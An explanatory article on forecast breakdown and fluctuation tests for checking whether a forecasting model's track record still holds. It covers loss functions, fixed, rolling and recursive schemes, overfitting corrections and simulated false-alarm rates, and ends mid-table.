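# Forecast breakdown and fluctuation tests: checking whether a forecaster's track record still holds

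## Forecasts, losses and what a track record can show

A forecast breakdown test is a statistical test of whether a forecasting model has become less accurate than its past performance implied. A related test, the fluctuation test, tracks the relative accuracy of two competing forecasters over time. The econometricians Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi published the first in 2009 and the second in 2010. Both tests address a problem for central banks, investors and anyone else who relies on a model. They trust the model because of its performance on old data, and conditions may have changed since.

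The American recession of 2007–09 is a standard example of a good track record that stopped holding. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, plotted forecasts of output growth three quarters ahead from the Federal Reserve and from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of economists. Both were roughly on target from 2003 to 2007, so anyone judging them by that record in 2007 would have seen nothing wrong, but they then badly underestimated how far output would fall.

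### Scoring a forecast

A forecast is a statement about an outcome that has not happened yet. It can come from an equation or a person's judgement. In the running example, a forecaster uses a small equation to predict next month's change in inflation, in percentage points, from this month's unemployment rate.

change in inflation next month = a + b × unemployment this month + noise

The forecaster does not know a and b and estimates them by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the sum of squared misses over the available data. Suppose the estimates are a = 2.73 and b = −0.44. Giacomini and Rossi (2005) used these coefficients to generate artificial data for trying out the test in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, the draft of their 2009 article. With unemployment at 5 percent, the forecast is 2.73 − 0.44 × 5 = 0.53. If inflation then rises by 1.53 points, the forecast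 error, outcome minus forecast, is 1.

A loss is a number that scores how bad one forecast was. The usual choice is squared error, which gives an error of 1 a loss of 1 and an error of 2 a loss of 4, whether the forecast was too high or too low. Another choice, absolute error, gives those errors losses of 1 and 2. The choice of loss can change which forecaster looks better. Suppose one forecaster makes four errors of 1, and another makes three perfect forecasts and one error of 3. The second has the lower average absolute error (0.75 against 1), but the first has the lower average squared error (1 against 2.25).

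Ideally the loss would measure how much harm results from acting on the forecast. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, explain that macroeconomists seldom manage this because they would need to know how much harm each action does in each possible future, and to forecast the whole range of outcomes instead of a single figure. So they use general-purpose losses such as the squared error. A verdict on a track record therefore applies only to the stated loss, and a different loss could reverse it.

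### Data for fitting and data for judging

In-sample loss is the loss on the data used to estimate the model. Out-of-sample loss is the loss on later data not used in the estimation. An analyst who already has the whole history can still produce out-of-sample losses by estimating the model with data up to some month, forecasting the next month, comparing the forecast with what happened, then moving forward a month and repeating.

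A forecasting scheme determines which data are used to estimate the model as time passes. Suppose the record covers 150 months, the first 50 are set aside for the initial estimate, and the analyst is now forecasting month 101.

- Under the fixed scheme, a and b still come from months 1 to 50.
- Under the rolling scheme, they come from the latest 50 months, 51 to 100.
- Under the recursive scheme, they come from everything so far, months 1 to 100.

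The scheme also determines the in-sample loss for each forecast, since that loss is an average over the same window. Giacomini and Rossi associate the fixed scheme with interest in performance before and after a particular date, and the other two schemes with forecasters who keep updating.

### Why new losses are higher even when nothing has changed

Even in a stable world, out-of-sample loss tends to exceed in-sample loss, because least squares fits a and b to the estimation sample, including chance patterns that do not repeat.

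The size of the effect is known exactly for a simple case. If the noise has variance σ² = 1 and the forecaster estimates k = 2 coefficients from m = 50 months, the fitted line has an expected total squared error of 48 over those months. The line with the true a and b has an expected total of 50. If the same 50 unemployment rates occurred again with fresh noise, the fitted line's expected total would be 52. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) derives the general result: each estimated coefficient lowers the expected total on the old data by σ² and raises it on the new data by σ². A new error is the sum of new noise and the distance between the fitted and true lines. These are independent, so the expected squared error is the sum of their expected squares. They are not independent on the old data, because fitting moves the line slightly towards each outcome.

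The gap per forecast is therefore 2σ²k/m, or 0.08 in the example (1.04 against 0.96). Statisticians call this gap "optimism". Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, give the formula as a special case of a theorem of Bradley Efron's, which covers any fitting method and in which the gap depends on how strongly each outcome influences its own fitted value. The figure 0.08 assumes that the old unemployment rates recur. If the predictor values are instead newly drawn from a normal distribution, and the linear model is correct, the gap is σ²(k/m + k/(m − k − 1)). With 2 coefficients and 50 observations, this is 0.083, almost the same as before. With 40 coefficients, it is about 5.2, while the simpler formula would give 1.6.

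Large modern models can have more parameters than observations and fit every data point exactly, which makes their in-sample loss zero. Patil and colleagues note that some such models still predict new data well. In-sample loss is a useless baseline for these models, because any error on new data would look like a deterioration.

Hansen (2010), in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, a preliminary paper, found a closer link between good fit and bad forecasts than these averages suggest. His opening example is a forecaster who estimates only a mean. Suppose ten observations average 0.3 above the true mean. Using their average instead of the true mean lowers the total squared error on those ten by 10 × 0.3² = 0.9, but raises the expected total on ten new observations by the same amount. The effect is largest when somebody tries many models and keeps the one that fitted best, because that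 model is likely to have been lucky. Hansen points out that this selection alone can produce a large gap between fit and forecasts while every parameter stays constant. So a forecaster whose record looks worse than its fit may simply have been chosen for its fit.

Estimation error shrinks with more data, and the schemes differ in how much data they use. Over the 100 forecasts in the example, estimation error adds about 4 to the expected total loss under the fixed scheme, which uses only the first 50 months of data. Under the recursive scheme it adds about 2.2, by Hansen's approximation k × log(1 + 100/50).

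### Telling a change from bad luck

Losses also vary by chance, so a few bad months prove little. A statistical test is a rule for deciding when a run of bad months is too bad to attribute to chance. The analyst starts from a null hypothesis, a claim to keep unless the data would be very surprising if it were true. Here the null hypothesis is that expected loss has not changed. The analyst divides the average excess loss by its standard error, the typical amount such an average varies by chance, and rejects the null hypothesis if the ratio exceeds a threshold. With enough data, the ratio roughly follows a normal distribution when the null hypothesis is true, so a threshold of 1.645 gives a false alarm about 5 percent of the time.

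A test's size is its probability of a false alarm, and its power is its probability of detecting a real change. Power depends on how large the change is and how many forecasts there are. Suppose the variance of the noise rises by 30 percent, errors are independent and normally distributed, and, for simplicity, the analyst knows the old expected loss exactly. A test with a size of 5 percent then detects the change about 60 percent of the time from 100 forecasts, and about 27 percent of the time from 25. A test that finds no change in a short record is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts are as accurate as before.

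The rule above is one-sided, since only losses above expectation count against the forecaster. Giacomini and Rossi chose this form for forecast breakdowns because a lower loss than expected is usually welcome. They make an exception for an investor who decides how much risk to take based on how precise the forecasts are. If the forecasts turn out better than the investor believed, the investor held the wrong portfolio, so the test should be two-sided and detect losses both above and below expectation.

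All this depends on getting the standard error right, and the textbook formula assumes that each loss is a fresh piece of evidence. Take the extreme case of two losses where the second always equals the first. Their average is no more certain than one of them alone. With n losses, the variance of the average is roughly

(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …) / n

where γ₀ is the variance of a single loss and γⱼ is the covariance between losses j months apart. The sum in brackets is the long-run variance: the variance of an average of possibly correlated observations, scaled up by their number. If the losses are independent, only γ₀ is left. If each month's loss has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, 0.25 with the one after and so on, halving each time, the sum is 3γ₀. A hundred losses then hold about as much information as 33 independent ones. An analyst who overlooked this would use a standard error too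 small by a factor of √3, and a test meant to raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time would raise one about 17 percent of the time.

Losses from economic forecasts tend to be correlated over time. Calm and turbulent periods come in clusters, so a large squared error tends to follow another large one even when the direction of the errors is unpredictable. Giacomini and Rossi give this as their reason for using a robust variance estimator, which adds up the estimated covariances between losses up to a chosen number of months apart. That number is hard to choose when the record is short, because the estimator misses some of the correlation with too few terms and becomes erratic with too many.

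### From "forecast failure" to three questions

Michael Clements and David Hendry, two econometricians working in Britain, were the first to state carefully the idea behind the breakdown test. In the abstract of *Forecasting economic processes* (1998), they warned that in-sample fit may be a poor guide to forecasts when a model's parameters change. In a 1999 book, they described forecast failure as a "deterioration in forecast performance relative to the anticipated outcome". Their non-technical *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (2008) gives a more formal definition, in which forecasts fail when they are significantly less accurate than the model's past fit, or an earlier forecast record, would lead one to expect. Their British examples include the stagflation of the 1970s and the depth of the early 1990s recession.

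Failure is defined relative to expectations, so inaccurate forecasts are not necessarily failures. Forecasts of a very volatile series may be poor every year without failing in this sense, because nobody had grounds to expect better. A forecaster who was superb and is now only good, however, has failed. Tests that compare a model's past residuals with its new errors go back at least to Gregory Chow's 1960 test. Giacomini and Rossi generalised the idea to a broad class of losses and to all three forecasting schemes. Their test uses the surprise loss, which is an out-of-sample loss minus the average in-sample loss. They regard consistency with past performance as a minimal requirement, which a model can meet without being a true description of the economy.

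Somebody checking a track record may want to know whether the forecaster is doing worse than it did in the past, whether it is doing worse than a rival, or whether it is biased, with errors that lean in one direction. The first and third questions concern what Rossi calls absolute forecasting ability, and the second concerns relative ability. A forecaster can do badly on one and well on another.

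Suppose the inflation equation's average loss rises from about 1 at fitting to 1.5 now, while the best available rival's is 2. The equation has deteriorated but is still the one to use. If instead its loss stays at 1 while a rival's falls to 0.7, the equation performs as well as it did at fitting, but a user should still switch to the rival or at least consider combining the two. The fluctuation test compares a forecaster with a rival, using the difference between their losses on the same events.

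Bias may not show up in either comparison. An economist who has always forecast inflation half a point too low is no worse than before and may well beat every rival. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors, so this bias adds 0.25 to it. Adding half a point to each new forecast would remove that 0.25 for as long as the bias lasts.

Choosing a research project is also a forecast, though people seldom write it down as one. A researcher who spends six months on one project implicitly predicts that it will be more valuable than the other projects they could have done in that time. As with inflation, the outcome is known only later, and the same three questions apply. A researcher who has been good at choosing projects may get worse at it when the field changes, may choose worse than a colleague working from the same list, or may be too optimistic year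 after year. An AI system that picks its own experiments is in the same position, but it may make far more choices in a month than a person makes in a career. In either case, an auditor needs an expectation for each project, recorded before the work starts, because the forecast error can't be calculated without one.

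## Forecast breakdown: new errors against the errors at fitting

Giacomini and Rossi's breakdown test compares a model's forecast errors with its errors at fitting. If the inflation equation had an average squared error of 1.0 over the months used to estimate its coefficients, then 1.0 is the expected loss. The test measures how far later losses exceed it and whether chance could explain the excess.

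Giacomini and Rossi finished a draft of the paper in December 2005, the European Central Bank issued it as a working paper in 2006, and the *Review of Economic Studies* published it in 2009. The variance factors, overfitting correction and simulated false-alarm rates below come from the 2005 draft. The statistic has the same form in the published article, as restated in Perron and Yamamoto's *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance* (2018) and in *Theory of Evolutionary Spectra for Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Inference* (2021).

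### The surprise loss and the test statistic

Let m be the number of months in the first estimation window and n the number of forecasts the analyst scores. With a record of 150 months, a window of 50 months and forecasts one month ahead, n is 100. For forecasts a year ahead, n is only 89, because the last outcome has to fall inside the record. The test has five steps.

1. Estimate the coefficients on the in-sample window, and compute the average loss over that same window.
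2. Forecast the next outcome and compute its loss.
3. Subtract the average in-sample loss from the new loss. The result is the surprise loss.
4. Move forward a month and repeat, re-estimating the coefficients if the scheme is rolling or recursive.
5. Average the n surprise losses, multiply by √n, and divide by σ̂, an estimate of the standard deviation of that product.

In symbols,

t = √n × (average surprise loss) / σ̂

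Suppose the average in-sample squared error is 1.0 and the next three forecast errors are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The losses are 0.25, 1 and 2.25, so the surprise losses are −0.75, 0 and 1.25, and their average is about 0.17. Individual surprise losses are often large in either direction, even when the model works as well as it ever did, so only the average is very informative. The analyst raises an alarm at the 5 percent level when t exceeds 1.645.

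### A wrong model can pass

The null hypothesis is that the expected average surprise loss is zero. Giacomini and Rossi state it at the coefficients that the estimates approach as data accumulate, so estimation error does not affect it. They require it to hold for every m and n, which amounts to requiring the same expected loss in every month. Casini (2018) explains the null in *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* by reasoning that a forecaster whose performance is stable should produce no systematic surprises.

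The test does not require the model to be correct. Suppose that inflation depends on oil prices as well as unemployment, and that the forecaster left oil out. Noise contributes 0.7 to the expected squared error and the missing oil prices contribute 0.3, so the expected loss is 1.0. If both contributions are the same in the next decade, the expected loss is still 1.0 and the null hypothesis is true. The estimates of a and b approach the values that give the best forecasts from unemployment alone, which econometricians call pseudo-true values. The null hypothesis requires these values to stay constant, but they may differ from the real effect of unemployment.

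The test compares new errors with the errors at fitting, so it can be used on the crude models that forecasters actually have. But a model with large, avoidable errors will pass if its errors were just as large at fitting, so a pass doesn't show that the model forecasts well. The predictors may also change. If the equation is right, a rise in average unemployment doesn't change the expected loss, because the loss at the true coefficients, a and b, comes only from noise.

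The draft requires the dependence between observations to die out as they get further apart, which excludes variables that wander without returning to a fixed level. It also requires the loss to vary smoothly with the coefficients, which rules out the absolute error because it has a kink at zero. Giacomini and Rossi say they adopted the smoothness condition for convenience and point to earlier work that shows how to relax it.

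The null hypothesis covers every month, but the statistic depends on a single average, so opposite changes can offset each other. If the expected loss is 1.5 for fifty months and 0.5 for the next fifty, the average surprise against a baseline of 1.0 is about zero, and the test will usually miss both changes.

### Why the standard error depends on the scheme

The average surprise loss is a weighted sum of all the losses in the record, old and new. The forecasting scheme determines the weights, which determine how much the average varies by chance. Below, S is the long-run variance of the losses.

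Under the fixed scheme, each of the n new losses has a weight of +1 in the total. Every surprise loss also subtracts the same in-sample average, and each old loss makes up 1/m of that average, so each old loss has a total weight of −n/m. The new losses add nS to the variance of the total, and the old losses add m × (n/m)² × S, which is (n²/m)S. The statistic uses √n times the average, which is the total divided by √n, so dividing the variance by n gives

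σ² = S × (1 + n/m)

In the variance factor 1 + n/m, the 1 comes from chance variation in the new losses, and the n/m comes from chance variation in the baseline, which is the average in-sample loss. With as many forecasts as fitting months, half the variance comes from the baseline. Treating the baseline as exact would then make the standard error too small by a factor of √2.

The statistic also equals the difference between the two average losses divided by √(S/m + S/n), the textbook comparison of two means. Similarly, Perron and Yamamoto put the old and new losses in a single series and show that the square of the fixed-scheme statistic is equivalent to a standard F-test for a change in mean at month m. The test is sensitive to where the change is placed, and the analyst seldom knows the right month in advance.

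Under the recursive scheme, a loss can count first as a new loss and later as an in-sample loss. The loss for month 101 enters as a new loss with a weight of +1. Month 101 then joins the in-sample window, so every later surprise loss subtracts a small share of its loss. With m = n = 100, its total weight falls to about 0.3. The loss for month 200 keeps its full weight, and the losses for the first 100 months end up with weights of about −0.7 each. The first 100 months contribute about 0.48S to the variance, and the later 100 contribute about 0.52S. Giacomini and Rossi's proof implies that in large samples the two parts add up to S for any ratio of n to m, so the factor is 1.

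Under the rolling scheme, more of the weights cancel. If n is at least m, a loss from the middle of the record first counts with a weight of +1. It then stays in the window for the next m months, and the surprise loss in each of those months subtracts 1/m of it, so its total weight is zero. Only the first m months, which the analyst never forecast, and the last m, which have not yet spent their full time in the window, keep nonzero weights. At each end the weights run evenly between 0 and 1 in size, so their squares average about 1/3. The two ends together give a factor of (2/3)(m/n).

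If n is smaller than m, no month both enters and leaves the window. With m = 100 and n = 50, the first 50 months contribute 0.083S, the next 50 contribute 0.25S and the 50 forecasts contribute 0.583S, for a total of 0.917S. In general, the total is [1 − (1/3)(n/m)²]S.

| Scheme | Variance factor | m = 100, n = 50 | m = 100, n = 100 | m = 100, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 + n/m | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
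| Rolling, n below m | 1 − (1/3)(n/m)² | 0.92 | – | – |
| Rolling, n at least m | (2/3)(m/n) | – | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Recursive | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Because of the zero weights, a rolling test over the whole of a long record would hardly register one year of unusually large noise in the middle if nothing else changed. That year would first raise the surprise losses and then, once it entered the baseline, lower them by about the same total.

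A small variance factor does not make a scheme better at detecting a change either, because the average surprise shrinks as well. Suppose the expected loss rises permanently by 0.3 just after month 100, with S = 2 and 100 forecasts to score. The expected average surprise is 0.3 under the fixed scheme, about 0.21 under the recursive scheme and about 0.15 under the rolling scheme, because the last two gradually include months with the higher loss in the baseline. After dividing by the matching standard errors, the expected statistics are about 1.50 (fixed), 1.48 (recursive) and 1.31 (rolling), so the recursive scheme does almost as well as the fixed one here and the rolling scheme does worse. Perron and Yamamoto recommend the fixed scheme for retrospective tests for this reason, though they accept that the other two usually include a better choice for forecasting in a changing world.

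These simple factors hold if the forecaster uses the same loss to estimate the model and to judge it, and if the covariance between two losses depends only on how far apart they are in time. The second condition means the losses can't be more erratic in one decade than in another. For squared errors, it rules out a change in how often extreme errors occur.

Giacomini and Rossi also give a general estimator that does not require the second condition. The analyst subtracts the overall mean from every loss, multiplies each result by its weight, and computes a robust variance from the weighted series. Both estimators require the correlation between losses to fade reasonably fast. In series with long memory, it fades so slowly that the sum defining the long-run variance does not converge. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) develops a version of the test for such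 series.

### When the analyst can ignore estimation error

The standard errors above don't account for sampling error in the forecaster's estimates of a and b. A different sample would have given different coefficients, and so different losses.

In large samples, an error in b doesn't matter if the expected slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss changes as a coefficient moves, is the same in every month. The error then changes the expected new loss and the expected in-sample loss by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes its effect.

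The condition holds automatically when the forecaster uses the same loss to estimate the model and to judge its forecasts. Least squares picks the coefficients at the bottom of the squared-error curve, where the slope is zero, so small errors in the coefficients raise the expected loss only slightly. If the estimate of a is wrong by 0.1, the expected squared error rises by 0.01. In general, estimation errors shrink in proportion to 1/√m and their effect on the loss in proportion to 1/m. Chance variation in the average loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so when m and n grow together, it eventually becomes much larger than the effect of estimation.

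The condition can fail when the two losses differ. For example, a forecaster might estimate the equation by least squares, while a central bank judges it by a loss that penalizes underpredicting inflation much more than overpredicting it. The least-squares coefficients don't minimize the bank's loss, so the slope of that loss isn't zero there. That slope depends on average unemployment, and if average unemployment differs between the two periods, the errors in the coefficients no longer cancel. The general estimator then needs two more terms, one for the variance of the coefficient estimates and one for their covariance with the losses. Giacomini and Rossi advise analysts to check the condition case by case.

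### Correcting for overfitting

Estimation has a small effect, but always in the same direction. It produces the optimism described earlier, 2σ²k/m per forecast, where σ² is the variance of the noise and k is the number of coefficients. Chance variation partly cancels across forecasts, while this gap accumulates, adding √n × 2σ²k/m to the numerator of the statistic over n forecasts. If m is fixed, that amount grows with n.

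Giacomini and Rossi subtract an estimate of it. The corrected statistic is

t = (√n × average surprise loss − c) / σ̂, with c = 2γσ²k

where γ is √n/m for the fixed and rolling schemes and ln(1 + n/m)/√n for the recursive scheme. The recursive correction is smaller because the estimation window keeps growing. The formula is for a linear model that the forecaster both estimates and judges by squared error. It also assumes that the noise has a constant variance and no correlation over time, and that the predictors behave alike throughout the record. The draft gives a more general expression for noise that breaks these assumptions, with σ²k replaced by a quantity computed from the estimated variances of the coefficients.

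Akaike's information criterion, a standard rule for comparing models of different sizes, leads to nearly the same number. It penalizes a model for each coefficient it uses, and Giacomini and Rossi show that this correction amounts to multiplying the in-sample loss by 1 + 2k/m before subtracting it. With three coefficients (k) and 100 months (m), a baseline of 1.0 becomes 1.06.

The correction is reliable only when the number of observations, m, is much larger than the number of coefficients, k. With 50 observations and 40 coefficients, it removes less than a third of the gap that Patil and colleagues' formula gives for newly drawn predictors, so a model of that size would still appear to have broken down.

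Whether to correct depends on what the analyst wants to know. Perron and Yamamoto treat the adjustment as optional because their concern is whether the forecasts have become unstable. An analyst with that concern should correct, since otherwise a harmless gap can look like a change in the world. For a user who expected the forecasts to be as accurate as the in-sample fit, the gap is a real shortfall in accuracy whatever caused it, and the uncorrected average surprise loss is the right measure of it.

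### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster uses the fixed scheme and a model with three coefficients. The average loss is 1.0 in sample and 1.3 out of sample, or 30 percent higher. The noise variance is 1, and the losses are independent with a variance of 2, the variance of squared errors when such noise is normal.

| | m = n = 100 | m = n = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| √n × 0.3 | 3.00 | 4.24 |
| σ̂ = √(2 × (1 + n/m)) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
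| Statistic | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| Correction c = 2 × (√n/m) × 1 × 3 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Corrected statistic | 1.20 | 1.91 |
| Alarm at 1.645? | No | Yes |

The same 30 percent deterioration raises an alarm with 200 months on each side but not with 100, with or without the correction. The corrected statistic is 1.20 with 100 months and 1.91 with 200. If nothing had changed, values at least that high would occur about 12 percent and 3 percent of the time, respectively. For the corrected test to raise an alarm, the average loss must reach about 1.39 with 100 months on each side, or about 1.26 with 200.

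Waiting for more forecasts would not have helped much. If the forecaster had kept the 100 fitting months and scored forecasts forever, the uncorrected statistic would have approached 0.3/√(2/100) = 2.12, the same value that 200 months on each side give. The corrected statistic would have approached 1.70, barely over the threshold. A short fitting period limits what the test can detect, however long the later record, because the analyst never learns precisely how good the model was at the start.

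The example also assumes that the losses are independent. If they were correlated as in the earlier example, the long-run variance would triple, from 2 to 6. The uncorrected statistics would then be about 0.87 and 1.22, and neither sample would raise an alarm.

### False alarms in simulations

The 5 percent false-alarm rate is a large-sample result. To check it in records of realistic length, Giacomini and Rossi generated artificial data in which nothing changed and counted how often the test raised an alarm. They drew 5,000 artificial histories from the running example's equation for each combination of 50, 100 or 150 fitting months and 50, 100 or 150 forecasts. They forecast one month ahead and used squared error both to estimate the equation and to judge the forecasts. With 5,000 histories, a true rate of 5 percent usually gives an observed rate between about 4.4 and 5.6 percent.

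In the simpler of their two designs, the predictor is random noise and the errors have constant variance. The false-alarm rates with the general variance estimator, before and after the overfitting correction, were as follows.

| Fitting months, forecasts | Fixed | Rolling | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 11.3% → 6.4% | 14.4% → 5.3% | 9.7% → 5.3% |
| 50, 150 | 16.8% → 9.5% | 49.2% → 6.8% | 12.8% → 6.5% |
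| 100, 100 | 9.6% → 5.7% | 10.9% → 5.7% | 8.1% → 5.2% |
| 150, 150 | 6.9% → 5.8% | 8.7% → 5.3% | 6.5% → 5.3% |

Without the correction, 50 fitting months are too few under any scheme. The worst case is the rolling scheme with 150 forecasts, which raises a false alarm in almost half of the histories. A rough calculation accounts for most of that rate. With two coefficients and 50 months, overfitting again adds 0.08 to each expected surprise loss, which adds √150 × 0.08 = 0.98 to the numerator. The rolling variance factor is (2/3)(50/150), or 0.22, so the numerator's standard deviation is √(2 × 0.22) = 0.67. The statistic therefore centres on about 1.47 instead of zero, and it exceeds 1.645 about 43 percent of the time. Under the fixed scheme the standard deviation is 2.83, so the same 0.98 shifts the statistic by only 0.35. The small rolling variance factor makes the test more prone to false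 alarms when the window is short.

Subtracting c removes nearly all of this. The remaining problem is the fixed scheme with 50 fitting months and 150 forecasts, where the false-alarm rate is still 9.5 percent after the correction. With the simple variance factors, it is 3.4 percent. The difference probably arises because squared errors are skewed, so a sample with a low average loss also tends to have a low variance. Three quarters of the general variance estimate comes from the 50 old losses. If those happen to be low, the baseline and the standard error are both too low, and each makes an alarm more likely. The simple estimator uses only the new losses, where a high average comes with a high variance, which makes alarms less likely. The correction can also lower the false-alarm rate too far. With 150 fitting months and 50 forecasts, the rate is about 3 percent even with the general estimator,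 so the test will miss more real breakdowns.

The other design is closer to real economic data. Giacomini and Rossi replaced the random predictor with the actual American unemployment rate up to August 2005 and made the noise more volatile after a large shock. After the correction, most false-alarm rates were between 3 and 9 percent. The fixed scheme with 50 fitting months was again the exception, with rates of 25.6 percent for 50 forecasts, 12.2 percent for 100 and 9.6 percent for 150.

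The 25.6 percent rate probably comes from extrapolation. The last 100 months of the series run from 1997 to 2005, so the forecaster estimates the line on the boom years up to mid-2001 and then applies it to the years after the 2001 recession, when unemployment was mostly higher. A small error in the slope matters much more outside the range of the fitting data than within it. The correction can't account for this because it assumes that the predictors behave the same way throughout. The rolling and recursive schemes re-estimate the line as new unemployment figures arrive, and their corrected rates in the same case are about 8 percent.

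In both simulation designs, the fitted equation has the same form as the equation that generated the data. The simulations therefore give no direct evidence on false alarms when the model is misspecified, and the claim that the test stays valid in that case rests on the mathematics.

Giacomini and Rossi also ran Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller's test for changes in a regression's coefficients on the same data. With the random predictor, its false-alarm rate was close to 5 percent. With actual unemployment, it raised an alarm in all 5,000 histories, although a and b never changed. Most tests of this kind can't distinguish a change in the coefficients from a change in the predictor's behaviour, and unemployment has long swings. The breakdown test avoids this problem under the fixed scheme because it uses the same estimates of a and b to compute both the old and the new losses. Gregory Chow's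 older test instead re-estimates the coefficients on the later data and compares the residuals from the two fits.

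## What makes forecasts break down, and what a rejection means

A rejection means that forecast losses have risen since the model was fitted by more than chance would explain, but it doesn't identify the cause. Outcomes may have become noisier, the relationship between the predictor and the outcome may have changed, or the model may have fitted the old data too closely. A forecaster can often adjust the model to a changed relationship, but can respond to noisier outcomes only by reporting more uncertainty.

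### Splitting the surprise loss

Giacomini and Rossi decompose the expected surprise loss into terms for changed parameters, for other changes in the world, and for estimation error, which includes overfitting. For a linear model and squared error, a few lines of algebra give the result directly. Take a model with one predictor x and no intercept, where the outcome is βx plus noise with variance σ². After fitting, the true slope becomes β + d and the noise variance rises by v, but the forecaster still predicts βx. The forecast error is then

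(β + d)x + noise − βx = dx + noise

Its square is d²x² + 2dx × noise + noise². The middle term averages zero because the noise is unrelated to x, so the expected loss is σ² + v + d²E(x²). Estimating k coefficients from m observations adds the optimism from earlier, which gives

expected surprise loss = v + d²E(x²) + 2σ²k/m

The 2005 draft has a factor of one half in front of the slope term, apparently by mistake. The half comes from a second-order expansion of the loss, in which the effect of a shift is half the second derivative times the square of the shift. For squared error, the expected second derivative is 2E(x²), so the 2 cancels the half. The draft's proof gives this second derivative correctly a few lines later, but the 2 is missing from its calculation of the slope term.

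E(x²) is the average squared value of the predictor, which can be much larger than the predictor's variance. Suppose unemployment averages 6 percent with a standard deviation of 1.5, so that E(x²) is 38.25. If the slope in the inflation equation moves from −0.44 to −0.34, the expected loss rises by 0.1² × 38.25, or 0.38. Nearly all of that increase, 0.36, comes from the forecasts now being 0.6 too low on average. A rise of 0.6 in the intercept would also have added 0.36.

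The breakdown test is insensitive to small shifts because the expected loss rises with the square of d. With a unit-variance predictor that averages zero, a slope shift of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected loss, but a shift of 0.1 adds only 0.01. Tests for a change in the coefficients respond in proportion to d itself. To detect a shift half as large equally often, they need about four times as much data, while the breakdown test needs about sixteen times as much.

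The comparison is less lopsided when the forecaster estimates with one loss and evaluates with another, because a small shift can then change the evaluation loss in proportion to d instead of d². The shift can also lower the evaluation loss if it happens to move forecasts in the direction that loss favours.

### Two causes that look the same

Suppose again that x has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and that the noise variance is 1. If the slope shifts by 0.5, the expected loss rises from 1 to 1.25. It rises by the same amount if the slope stays fixed and the noise variance rises to 1.25.

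If x and the noise are also normal and independent from month to month, the forecast errors have exactly the same distribution in both cases. With 100 fitting months and 100 forecasts under the fixed scheme, the test rejects about 30 percent of the time in either case. No test that uses only the sequence of forecast errors could tell the two cases apart.

Regressing the new errors on x helps tell the two worlds apart. In the first world, the errors tend to be positive when x is high and negative when x is low, so the slope is near 0.5, while in the second world it is near zero. The standard error of the slope is about 0.14, including the uncertainty in the original estimate. The analyst would therefore usually find the shifted slope with this regression, even though the breakdown test would usually miss it.

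Changes can also cancel out. If the slope shifts by 0.5 while the noise variance falls from 1 to 0.75, the expected loss remains 1 and the test has no change to detect. Passing is the correct result, because the forecasts are as accurate as before, but it doesn't show that re-estimating the slope could reduce the expected loss to about 0.75. This combination is plausible in economic data. Rossi notes that the volatility of several American macroeconomic series fell sharply in the mid-1980s, and a model whose coefficients shifted at that time could easily have passed.

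### Unstable parameters and unstable accuracy

The cancelling case shows that parameters can change without changing forecast accuracy. Rossi argues that accuracy can also change even if the parameters stay constant, and gives four small theoretical examples, two about a single model and two about a comparison between models.

In her first example, the outcome is βx plus noise, and the forecaster always predicts zero. The expected loss is the noise variance plus β² times the variance of x. If β doubles from 0.5 to 1 while the variance of x falls from 1 to 0.25, that product stays at 0.25. The forecaster's accuracy therefore doesn't change, even though the true relationship is twice as steep.

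In a companion example, β is constant and only the variance of x changes. If β is 0.5, the noise variance is 1, and the variance of x rises from 1 to 4, the expected loss rises from 1.25 to 2. The same could happen to the inflation forecaster who left out oil prices, which contributed 0.3 to an expected loss of 1.0. If the variance of oil prices tripled, they would contribute 0.9 and the expected loss would be 1.6, even though oil affected inflation as before. If oil prices and unemployment are unrelated, the best values of a and b would not change either, so there would be no change for a test of those coefficients to detect.

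Two models can also stay equally accurate relative to each other while the slope changes. One of Rossi's examples, taken from her 2010 article with Giacomini, compares a model that estimates the slope on x from a rolling window with one that always predicts zero. The first model loses accuracy because of estimation error and an out-of-date slope, and the second because it ignores x. These losses can be equal. Suppose the noise variance is 1, every x is either 1 or −1, and the slope averaged 0.2 over the 50 months in the window. If the slope next month is 0.15, the first model's expected squared error exceeds the noise variance by 0.05² for the outdated slope plus 1/50 for estimation error, a total of 0.0225. The second model's exceeds it by 0.15², which is also 0.0225. Rossi gives the formula for a path of slopes that keeps the two models equally accurate in every month.

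Her last example compares a model that has the correct, constant slope with a forecast equal to the average of the last 50 outcomes. The slope is 0.5 and the noise variance is 1. The correct model's expected advantage is about 0.28 when the variance of x is 1. It rises to about 1.04 once the variance of x has been 4 throughout the 50-outcome window, although no coefficient has changed.

Unlike the variance examples, some of these examples need a precise coincidence for the cancellations to occur, so they show what can happen but not how often. Rossi concludes that anyone interested in forecasting performance should evaluate the forecasts directly instead of testing the parameters for breaks. She also cites the econometrician Francis Diebold's 2015 caution that forecast tests may waste statistical power when a researcher wants to examine a particular feature of a model.

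Perron and Yamamoto regard the two sorts of test as complementary because each has high power where the other has low power. In their example, the outcome depends on one predictor until some date and on a different one afterwards. The forecaster has no data on the new predictor and continues to use the old one. If the new predictor varies little, forecast losses rise only a little, but the change in the old predictor's coefficient is easy to detect. If the new predictor varies a lot, forecast losses rise sharply, but the variation adds noise to the regression and hides the change in the coefficient.

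### What the simulations found

Giacomini and Rossi compared the breakdown test with Elliott and Müller's test for changes in coefficients by simulating several kinds of change. The forecaster in these simulations estimates only a mean. Shifts in the mean range from zero to two standard deviations of the noise, and increases in the noise variance, which starts at 1, range from zero to two. Giacomini and Rossi simulated 5,000 histories for each size of change.

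| What changes | Breakdown test | Elliott and Müller's test |
|---|---|---|
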